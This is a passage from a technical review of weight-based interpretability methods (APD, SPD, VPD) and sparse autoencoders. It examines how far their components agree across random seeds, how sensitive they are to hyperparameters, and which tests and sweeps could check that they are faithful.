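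The search for a single prediction uses an adversary that works on one prompt, but this adversary can choose masks only for subcomponents that the importance function rated above zero. The others receive random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues impose this restriction so that the adversary cannot exploit noise from the many idle subcomponents. The search also keeps the importance of every subcomponent rated zero at zero. If the importance function wrongly rated a necessary subcomponent at zero on this prompt, the search cannot restore it, and the adversary cannot deliberately remove it to reveal the mistake.

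One can check for such mistakes by rerunning the search on a sample of prompts, with all subcomponents eligible and the target model's full output as the goal. Any subcomponent whose importance starts at zero and becomes high would be a possible error of the importance function. Since the search could also find a solution that the target model doesn't use, one would then have to remove the subcomponent from the target model and see whether the prediction changes.

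A simpler check is to publish the distribution of errors over tokens. For each kind of mask, this could include the median KL divergence, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the maximum, and the worst tokens with their contexts. Bushnaq and colleagues list only average losses for the decomposition, but they show the divergence token by token for an edited version of the model, so the measurement is straightforward.

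That edit also shows that a comparison between methods can depend on which tokens are averaged. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output vector of one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. They compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had the better trade-off between the intended change and side effects when they measured side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon, but not across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures.

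The most useful way to sort the decomposition's errors would be by how rare each token's important subcomponents are. If the worst tokens mainly depend on rare subcomponents, the importance function has probably given those subcomponents too little importance on the inputs where they matter. If the errors are small and similar everywhere, the importance penalty is more likely the cause, and a weaker penalty should reduce them.

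## Different random seeds, different components

The subcomponents start training as random vectors determined by the random seed. If a network has one definite set of mechanisms and a method finds them all, every seed should give the same components, perhaps in a different order. One can test this by decomposing a model several times, changing only the seed, and measuring how well the components match.

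Bushnaq and colleagues trained both VPD and transcoders with different random seeds on their four-layer language model. They measured the agreement between seeds with mean max cosine similarity (MMCS).

| Items compared | MMCS between seeds | MMCS before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, output vectors $U$ | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, input vectors $V$ | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents $UV^\top$ | 0.28 | 0.01 |
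| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 | – |

The last column shows the similarity expected by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, but the closest match among a few thousand random candidates has a similarity of about 0.13. The components from two trained VPD runs are therefore much more similar than chance would produce, but much less similar than if both runs had found the same components. The figures have no error bars, so the small difference between 0.28 and 0.32 is hard to judge.

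### What the matrix figure adds

The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors:

$$\cos(uv^\top,\, u'v'^\top) = \cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v').$$

The product of VPD's two vector figures is 0.25, close to the 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Two effects can make these numbers differ. If subcomponents with well-matched $U$ vectors also tend to have well-matched $V$ vectors, the average of the products is higher than the product of the averages. The second effect lowers the whole-subcomponent figure, because a whole subcomponent must be matched to the same partner in both vectors, whereas $U$ and $V$ can have different best partners when compared separately. Before training, only the second effect operates, and the whole-subcomponent figure of 0.012 is below the product of 0.016.

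The matrix figure is the stricter measure, and unlike the vector figures, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary signs of $U$ and $V$. Its average of 0.28 also implies that many subcomponents match only partly, or in only one of their two vectors. If 41% of the subcomponents had an exact counterpart in the other run and the rest matched no better than chance, the average for the $U$ vectors would be about 0.48, as observed, but the average for whole subcomponents would be 0.41 instead of 0.28. At most about 28% of the subcomponents can have an exact counterpart.

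### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders

VPD runs with different seeds agree slightly more than transcoders trained on the same signal, the model's final output. Transcoders trained layer by layer agree much more than either. They must match every number in a layer's output, while training on the final output leaves the intermediate values free as long as the predictions are right. Changing only the objective can therefore raise agreement between transcoders from 0.44 to 0.81 on the same target model, so low agreement isn't necessarily due to the network itself.

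The features that sparse autoencoders learn also depend on the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They paired the features of two runs one to one to maximise the average similarity. They did this twice, once comparing encoder vectors and once comparing decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

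By this standard, two autoencoders with about 131,000 units each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two smaller autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, shared 42%. With nine seeds, about 35% of the units in a run had no counterpart in any other run. Some of these unmatched units had good explanations of what they responded to. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the most similar unit in the other run was 0.10.

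These percentages are not comparable with an MMCS. If both vectors of a VPD subcomponent match to at least 0.7, the whole matrix matches to at least 0.49, so at most 58% of the subcomponents can pass the test when the average is 0.28. The actual share could be well above or well below 30%. The pattern also seems to differ, because Paulo and Belrose found two clusters, one with close matches and one without, whereas VPD's figures imply a lot of partial matching.

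Runs agree more in other settings. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Their autoencoders were smaller, and they compared only the output vectors. Masking four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to the reconstruction, and the explanations of unstable features more often concerned fragments of words.

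### Cases where the runs agree

SPD reliably found the known mechanisms of the simpler toy models, with MMCS values near 1. Bushnaq and colleagues mention some sensitivity to the seed in the models that spread their computation over two or three layers. The simple cases show that SPD can reach the same answer from different starting points if the model is small and the answer is clear-cut.

One result on the language model itself is also encouraging. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the part of a network that processes chosen inputs, and leave the rest of each matrix in one large catch-all component. They applied this method to the VPD model with just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and two seeds. The $V$ vectors of the two runs were highly similar, and the $U$ vectors also agreed well,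 though less so in the query and key matrices.

However, different seeds can hardly produce different components when the target is only two short prompts. A matrix $W$ that processes a single activation vector $x$ needs only one piece, which must write in the direction $Wx$ whatever the seed. Vigouroux and Sharkey show this effect in the toy model with an identity matrix in the middle. With one feature as the target, their method returned one piece, which maps that feature's direction to itself. With three features, it returned the whole rank-two matrix. For the two Python prompts, it found 77 subcomponents, about three per matrix, while the full VPD decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same inputs. Many of the 77 are therefore probably sums of subcomponents that a broader set of inputs would separate.

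### Why the runs might disagree

Runs with different seeds may stop in different local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Paulo and Belrose give this explanation for sparse autoencoders, whose loss has many local optima. In their experiments, longer training increased the overlap between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Unfinished training therefore explains part of the disagreement among autoencoders. Local optima could still explain the rest, because more training doesn't necessarily get a run out of one.

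Alternatively, both runs may have found the same mechanisms but split them into pieces along different axes, which is possible if the mechanisms have a rank above one. If we assume for simplicity that a mechanism's pieces are perpendicular and equally strong, and that the axes are random, a piece's best match has an average similarity of 0.82 for a mechanism of rank two and 0.28 for one of rank 16. Two runs that found the same rank-16 mechanisms would therefore reproduce VPD's figure.

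Some high-rank mechanisms with arbitrary axes probably exist and would lower the average agreement between seeds, but VPD's sparsity makes them unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. At a typical position, 205 subcomponents are important across 24 matrices, or about 8.5 per matrix. If every mechanism had rank 16 within its matrix, the average matrix would use about half a mechanism at a time. The required rank would be lower if the pieces of a mechanism were not perpendicular, but large pieces that nearly cancel do poorly under ablation.

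There may also be many decompositions that are equally good but differ by more than a choice of axes. In the 64-circuit ping-pong network, for example, merging the circuits by origin neuron works as well as merging them by target neuron. If all the weights are equal, a piece from one version overlaps with a piece from the other in one of eight entries. Their similarity is then

$$\frac{w^2}{\sqrt{8}\,w\cdot\sqrt{8}\,w} = \frac18 ,$$

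and regrouping cannot reconcile the two versions without merging everything. VPD's frequency penalty removes this particular ambiguity, but not the freedom to mix two circuits that are always important together.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also describe what they call system drift. Attention scores depend on dot products between queries and keys, so rotating both in the same way changes no score. If the subcomponents of the query and key matrices drift together, the output stays correct even though neither set matches the original weights. Ablation should prevent this because it combines drifted queries with original keys. But the $U$ vectors show lower agreement in these two matrices, so Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that some drift remains. VPD's subcomponents should be less able to drift because they must add up to the original matrices.

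Local optima can be hard to distinguish from equally good decompositions in practice. If two runs end in different local optima with nearly the same loss, the loss gives an analyst no reason to prefer one description of the network over the other.

### Why grouping helped so little

Adding up the pieces of each mechanism closes only about 5% of the gap between the similarity and 1. If different axes were the main problem, adding up the pieces should remove it, and the similarity should rise much closer to 1.

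But grouping helps only if it succeeds in both runs. If one run combines the $r$ equal pieces of a mechanism and the other leaves them separate, the similarity is $1/\sqrt r$, which is 0.71 for rank two and 0.25 for rank 16. Both are slightly lower than the similarity between ungrouped pieces. Groups with wrong members also hide agreement. If both runs find the same piece but each groups it with a different unrelated piece of equal size, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.5.

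VPD's groups are doubtful because Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully, and because VPD's cut-off recovered the known groups less well than unrounded importances did in Mayner's toy-model comparison. Groups of one subcomponent would also leave the average unchanged, however well the method handled the others. The small rise is therefore weaker evidence against the high-rank explanation than it looks, and the sparsity figures are stronger evidence.

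### Does agreement matter?

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these results matter, because they doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition. Neural networks may learn so well partly because many settings of the weights solve the same problem. Similarly, many different sets of components may all be mechanistically faithful. Other things being equal, Bushnaq and colleagues would like different seeds to produce the same components, but they think faithfulness is probably closer to what a method should achieve.

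Agreement between runs proves little on its own. Singular value decomposition has no random seed, so its runs always agree, but it cannot find five mechanisms in a matrix with two rows. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders of an older design, which penalizes activation size. Only 0.3% of their features were unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design at similar sparsity. Selecting methods by agreement alone could therefore lead to worse descriptions.

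However, this defence assumes that the differing decompositions are faithful, and the adversarial tests don't settle whether this is true for VPD. Two runs can disagree because the network allows several faithful descriptions, or because neither description is faithful. Vigouroux and Sharkey list unfaithful mechanisms first among the reasons two runs might differ. Low agreement is therefore a reason to examine faithfulness more closely, and it shouldn't be dismissed until faithfulness is established.

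Comparing features across seeds can also expose errors that are easy to miss when the features have readable labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic explanations could still score highly, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. A similar control would be useful for VPD, since much of the case for its subcomponents rests on how interpretable they are.

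How much uniqueness matters also depends on the claim an analyst wants to make. If removing a subcomponent from the target model changes "her" to "his", that remains true even if another run divides the weights differently. Uniqueness matters more for claims about everything in a network. Paulo and Belrose point out that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. But if another run can divide the same computation differently, a search for a "lying" component could find nothing in one decomposition and something in the next. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

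Weight components have an advantage here because, together with the remainder, they account for all the weights. But the computation of interest could still be spread across several components with harmless labels. To rule this out, an analyst would need to examine combinations of components or compare several runs.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about two trained runs:

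| Explanation | Similarity after correct grouping | Space used on the same input | Final losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different local optima | stays low | differs | may differ |
| Same mechanisms, different axes | near 1 | nearly the same | nearly equal |
| Other equally good decompositions | stays low | can differ | nearly equal |

Comparing the spaces that components span avoids the grouping problem. Gerasimov and colleagues made this comparison for the unstable features of their autoencoders. Individual features rarely recurred, but the main directions of the space they spanned in one run also captured most of the corresponding features in other runs. The researchers then built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane, but the features in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the ordinary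 features reappeared in nearly every run.

The artificial data show that shared low-dimensional spaces can produce this kind of instability. The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret because the spaces are large. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the total, and even a random direction has about 60% of its squared length in a space of that size. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

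A version of this test for VPD could be much more sensitive. It would take a subcomponent that is important at one position in a text in the first run, and measure the fraction of its $U$ vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the same matrix's important $U$ vectors at that position in the second run. With about 8.5 such vectors in 768 dimensions, the fraction expected by chance is only about 1%. A fraction near 100% for subcomponents that have no close individual match would strongly support the explanation that the two runs chose different axes for the same space. One should repeat the calculation for $V$, because two runs could write to the same space while reading from different ones.

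Another test would compare the positions where subcomponents are important instead of comparing their vectors. If two runs split the same mechanism along different axes, and the network uses all of its pieces together, the pieces should be important at the same positions in both runs. If one run had merged the ping-pong circuits by origin and the other by target, the positions would differ. Subcomponents that are important at many positions would overlap by chance, so the comparison has to correct for frequency. Neither this test nor the space comparison seems to have been published for VPD, although both could use the decompositions that Bushnaq and colleagues trained.

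To test for local optima, one could start a second run from the first run's finished subcomponents, after a small random change to them, and use new random masks. If the second run returned to the same solution, that would show the solution is a stable optimum. Runs from unrelated starting points would show whether other solutions have equally low losses. If the runs with the lowest losses also agreed most with one another, better optimisation might be enough to increase agreement.

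It would also help to report agreement by how often each subcomponent is important. MMCS weights a subcomponent needed once in 100,000 positions the same as one needed at every position. If only the common ones match, as with the autoencoders, an average of 0.28 would be much less worrying for most uses of the decomposition, but still a problem for anyone searching for rare behaviour.

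## Results that depend on hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the coefficients of the loss terms. Unlike the random seed, which is arbitrary, each setting encodes a view of what a good decomposition looks like. If a small change in a setting changes the components, the components partly reflect the researchers' choices and not only the network.

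### How many components APD may use

APD requires researchers to choose $k$, the average number of components that may be active per input, so they need to know roughly how many mechanisms the network uses at a time. In a toy model this is easy to estimate, because it should be close to the average number of active features. Braun and colleagues used these settings:

| Toy model | Active features per input | $k$ | Simplicity coefficient ÷ minimality coefficient |
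|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 0.7 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 features, 50 neurons, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 10 |
| 100 features, 50 neurons, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 3.5 |
| Hand-built trigonometric network | 0.2 | 0.222 | 1 |

In the one-layer model with 100 features, the higher value of $k$ spread some features over several components, while $k = 1$ produced more components that held two features. At $k = 1$, about half of all batches contain more active features than active components, so APD does better when one component handles two features.

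The value 1.28 was meant to make such batches very rare, but the margin needed depends on the batch size. Braun and colleagues mention a batch size of 256 when explaining their choice, but list 2,048 in their training details. With 256 inputs, a $k$ of 1.28 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average number of active features per input. With 2,048 inputs, a $k$ of 1.10 gives the same margin. If the batch size was 2,048, APD had more spare components than it needed, which would have made the spreading worse.

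Setting $k$ below the average number of active features doesn't always cause mergers. In the model with 40 features, $k$ was half that average, yet APD found the columns with an MMCS of 0.996. This may be because many active features are weak. Their values are uniform between 0 and 1, so the weaker half contributes only an eighth of the total squared size, and omitting it adds little error.

Bushnaq and colleagues say in the SPD paper that APD finds the right mechanisms only for a very narrow range of hyperparameters, and single out $k$ as the main problem. The APD paper instead reports that the loss coefficients mattered more than $k$, while the learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of steps mattered little. Neither paper gives the limits of the working range, and comparing the values 1 and 1.28 is not enough to find them.

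There is other evidence that APD was fragile. With five features, it worked only after Braun and colleagues computed the attributions from the decomposition instead of the target model, a change that did not help elsewhere. On the hand-built network, small changes to the settings produced very different results. Braun and colleagues had fewer such problems with larger toy models and hoped that scaling up would help, but Bushnaq and colleagues later found that APD worked poorly on networks with more than two layers.

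### The importance penalty in SPD

SPD has no $k$, but researchers must still choose the coefficient of the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues tried five coefficients on the one-layer model with 100 features and 50 neurons. For each coefficient, they gave the model one active feature at a time, with a value of 0.75, and recorded the importance of every subcomponent.

- At the two lowest coefficients, a single feature made many subcomponents of the input matrix important.
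- At the middle one, each feature had one important subcomponent in the input matrix, and the output matrix had 50 subcomponents that were important together.
- At the two highest, the output matrix split into about 100 pieces, roughly one per feature, and many pieces also had a small importance for other features. The largest importances fell far below 1, and reconstruction got worse.

SPD's penalty favors splitting the output matrix. With one active feature, the undivided matrix needs 50 subcomponents and an ideal split needs one, so splitting lowers the penalty by about 49 times the coefficient, or 0.00049 at the published coefficient of 0.00001. The undivided matrix has the lower total loss only if splitting raises the reconstruction losses by more than this amount. At ten times the coefficient, the threshold is ten times as large.

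However, part of the splitting may come from an implementation detail. SPD lets the importance function output negative values when it computes the masks, because a hard limit at zero would stop the function from learning when its raw value is negative. Negative raw values are multiplied by 0.01, so a raw value of −50 becomes an importance of −0.5. The mask is then uniform between −0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would have at zero importance. The importance penalty counts the negative importance as zero.

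Training can adjust the average contribution of a supposedly unimportant subcomponent without being penalized. These adjustments could compensate for some of the interference between the pieces of a split output matrix, making the split look better than it should. The published plots would not show this, because they clip importances to between 0 and 1. The splitting at high coefficients is good evidence about the penalty only if it also occurs when all masks stay between 0 and 1.

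The number of available subcomponents also matters. In one experiment, SPD had exactly 100 for each matrix, so it could not have found more than the 100 it found in the input matrix. This limit is a less serious objection because the models with two and three layers had 400 and 500 available and still ended with 100 and 102 in each input matrix.

### Why some networks are easier to tune for

Bushnaq and colleagues say the penalty coefficient needs much less precise tuning than $k$. If unused mechanisms had no effect on the output and training had no noise, any coefficient just above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. In practice, unused mechanisms interfere slightly with the output, so the coefficient must be high enough to outweigh this interference but low enough to keep the importances of real mechanisms near 1.

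The one-weight example from the discussion of shrinkage gives a rough idea of the range. If removing a subcomponent completely causes a squared error of $a$, and the penalty has coefficient $\lambda$ and exponent 1, training minimises

$$\frac{a(1-g)^2}{3} + \lambda g,$$

and the best importance is $g = 1 - 3\lambda/(2a)$, or zero if this is negative. Suppose a real mechanism has $a = 1$ and an interfering one has $a = 0.01$. The interfering one gets an importance of zero if $\lambda$ is at least 0.0067, and the real one keeps an importance of at least 0.95 if $\lambda$ is at most 0.033. The coefficient can therefore vary by a factor of five. If the interfering mechanism had $a = 0.05$, only a single value would work, and with anything larger none would.

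The exact value of the coefficient matters little if used mechanisms have much larger effects than unused ones. In a language model there may be no such gap, since some mechanisms probably change the prediction a lot, others slightly, and many by amounts in between. The coefficient then sets the effect size below which the decomposition leaves a mechanism out. Two researchers could choose different values and both be right, as long as they state the level of detail they want.

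### Tuning VPD

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. The first three in the table typically need the most adjustment.

| Setting | Published value | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance penalty coefficient | 0.0002 | too many subcomponents important at once | collapsed decomposition, poor reconstruction |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | not stated | not stated |
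| Adversary's learning rate | 0.01 | not stated | not stated |
| Frequency penalty coefficient | 0.0001 | fewer subcomponents, each with too many roles | too much pressure towards sparsity |
| Subcomponents per matrix | 512 to 3,584 | no room for all subcomponents | training works less well |
| Remainder penalty coefficient | 10,000,000 | subcomponents don't add up to the weights | training suffers, but only at extreme values |

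The recipe doesn't list symptoms of badly set learning rates, although the two learning rates are among the hardest settings to get right. The adversary's rate also has to suit the ordinary one. In the published run, the adversary's rate stays constant after a short warm-up while the ordinary rate falls to a tenth of its initial value, so the ratio of the adversary's rate to the ordinary rate rises from 200 to 2,000. Rates that work together at the start could therefore be poorly matched by the end.

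A small gap between the adversarial and random losses during training may mean that the adversary is too slow to keep up with the subcomponents, since outdated masks should do little more damage than random ones. The published run's final losses of 0.57 (adversarial) and 0.24 (random) suggest that its adversary kept up at least partly. But a gap doesn't show that the adversary is strong enough, because fresh adversarial masks produced a larger error.

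A failing run can also be hard to recognise early. The number of important subcomponents keeps falling during training, so a high count halfway through may be normal. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the importance loss at that stage predicts the final count better than the current count does.

### The frequency penalty and the batch size

As a starting point, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest setting the frequency coefficient to half the importance coefficient. This makes the frequency penalty sound like the smaller of the two, but it is usually the larger. If a subcomponent is fully important at $n$ positions in a batch, each use adds

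$$0.0002 + 0.0001\,\log_2(1+n)$$

to the summed penalty before averaging over positions. The second term is larger than the first as soon as $n$ exceeds 3. A batch in the published run has 32,768 positions, so a subcomponent that is important at 1% of them has an $n$ of about 328, and the frequency term accounts for 81% of its penalty.

The final training loss also indicates that the frequency penalty is larger than the importance penalty. Together they come to 1,102 before multiplying by the coefficient of 0.0002. About 205 subcomponents are important per position, and each can add at most 1 to the importance penalty, so roughly four fifths of the total must come from the frequency penalty. Tuning the importance coefficient alone therefore adjusts the smaller part of the pressure towards sparsity.

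The formula also makes the result depend on the batch size, which isn't among the six settings. Unless a subcomponent is very rare, doubling the batch doubles $n$ and adds 0.0001 to the penalty for each use, which has the same effect as raising the importance coefficient by half. Reducing the batch from 64 texts to 16 to save memory would subtract 0.0002 per use, which is equivalent to removing the importance penalty entirely. Reproducing the published balance with a different batch size therefore requires changing the importance coefficient too.

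### How many subcomponents are alive?

Even after training, the reported result depends on the cut-off for counting a subcomponent as alive. The main VPD decomposition has 9,972 alive subcomponents by mean importance, but between 6,500 and 7,000 by how often they are active. The 205 important subcomponents per position are therefore 2.1% of the alive subcomponents by the first count and about 3% by the second.

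Mean importance and activation counts can give different results when activations are small. A subcomponent with importance 1 at one position in a million has the same mean importance as one with importance 0.001 at a thousand positions in a million. If every activation above zero is counted, the second is active a thousand times as often as the first, but with a cut-off of 0.01 it is never active. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer mean importance because many subcomponents have very small activations that don't seem to mean anything, which makes it hard to choose a cut-off for counting.

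They recommend plotting the logarithm of every subcomponent's mean importance after a trial run. They say this spectrum typically drops sharply between the subcomponents that are in use and those that are not. If it does, the exact cut-off hardly matters, which would be a strong argument for this measure. Publishing the spectrum for the main run, and the count at cut-offs of, say, $10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, would show how much the figure of 9,972 depends on the cut-off.

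But the sample has to be large enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest averaging over a batch, but a subcomponent that the network needs once in a million positions would look unused in about 97% of batches of 32,768 positions. A spectrum from one batch can show whether there are enough subcomponents for common mechanisms, but not how many rare mechanisms exist.

The spectrum also helps in choosing the number of subcomponents for the next run. Bushnaq and colleagues advise staying within about a factor of two of the number in use. Their main run had almost four times as many as it used overall, and more than eleven times as many in the second layer. The earlier comparison of budgets suggests that a larger surplus does little harm, so this advice is probably cautious.

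### Choosing settings without a known answer

In a toy model, researchers can adjust the hyperparameters until the decomposition matches the known mechanisms. A match shows that the method can find the right mechanisms, but not that researchers would have chosen the same hyperparameters without knowing those mechanisms in advance. In a language model, the mechanisms aren't known, so researchers have to use other measures to choose the hyperparameters.

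Bushnaq and colleagues particularly recommend measuring the error under fresh adversarial masks and the number of important subcomponents per position. Both are needed because rating every subcomponent fully important would bring the error close to zero, while a very strong penalty would leave few important subcomponents but a large error.

Between these extremes, the two measures show a trade-off but don't determine which setting to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the number of important subcomponents should be well below the rank of the matrix, which is typically 768 for the MLP matrices in their model. The published decomposition has about 8.5 per matrix, but one with ten times as many would also pass, so the test rules out only very poor settings. The adversarial error has no natural threshold either. It also depends on the attack, so two settings can be compared only if the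 attack uses the same number of steps and the same adversarial learning rate for both.

These measures are also poor guides for setting the frequency penalty. Neither penalises mergers, so a coefficient that is too low could score at least as well on both as a suitable one. To notice the problem, researchers have to examine what the subcomponents respond to, which has the difficulties described in the section on mergers.

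The SPD paper also proposes checking that the decomposed model performs almost as well as the original, judged by how much training a language model needs to reach the same score. The published VPD decomposition recovers 27% of the training compute under random masks, a loss that is hard to call negligible. Another proposed check is to estimate how much interference unused mechanisms should cause and accept no more error than that. This is sensible in principle, but for a language model the estimate requires assumptions about the mechanisms that the decomposition is meant to find.

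The most promising proposal is to test the method on mechanisms that are already known. For example, each token should have its own mechanism in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. The published VPD run left this matrix out. Including it would give researchers thousands of known mechanisms, from very common to very rare, and they could see how rare a mechanism has to be before the method starts to miss it or merge it with others.

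Another suggested test is to insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and check whether the method recovers it as one high-rank component. A full identity matrix would be a harsh test with VPD's published coefficients. It has rank 768 and the network would use it at every position, so keeping all of it important would add about 1.3 to the loss. The two reconstruction terms together contributed only 0.41 at the end of the published run. Training would probably drop any direction if removing it raised the reconstruction loss by less than 0.0017, even though the correct answer includes every direction.

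A better test might insert several small mechanisms that differ in rank and in how often they are active. If a hyperparameter setting recovered a rank-two mechanism active at 1% of positions but missed one active at 0.01%, that would suggest the setting misses rare mechanisms. Failure to recover an inserted mechanism would be a good reason to reject a setting, but success would not guarantee that the setting is right for the rest of the model, because inserted mechanisms may be cleaner than those a network learns.

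### What a sweep should report

A useful sweep would vary the importance coefficient over a wide range, with several seeds at each value. For every run, it would report the adversarial error under one fixed attack, the number of important subcomponents at several cut-offs, and the spectrum of mean importances over a stated number of tokens. It should include failed runs, so that readers can distinguish a success rate of one in twenty from one of nineteen in twenty.

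It should also compare the components, because two settings can have similar scores but different components. Runs that differ only in their seed have an average similarity of 0.28 for whole subcomponents. If runs with neighbouring coefficients are about as similar, changing the coefficient affects the components no more than changing the seed does. If they are much less similar, the coefficient has its own effect on how the network is described.

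A sweep should vary the importance coefficient together with the frequency coefficient, and the ordinary learning rate together with the adversary's, because the settings in each pair interact. Testing even five values of each setting in a pair, with three seeds per combination, would take 75 runs. At 400,000 steps per run, that is a lot of compute, but such a sweep should take much less on the two-layer model trained on simple stories.

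Repeating a few specific findings at each setting would most help anyone who wants to use the results. One could check whether the decomposition still separates the information that a princess is female from the response to the verb "lost", and whether removing that information still changes "her" to "his". A finding that holds across a tenfold change in the importance coefficient is much more convincing than one reported at a single setting, even if the exact list of subcomponents changes.
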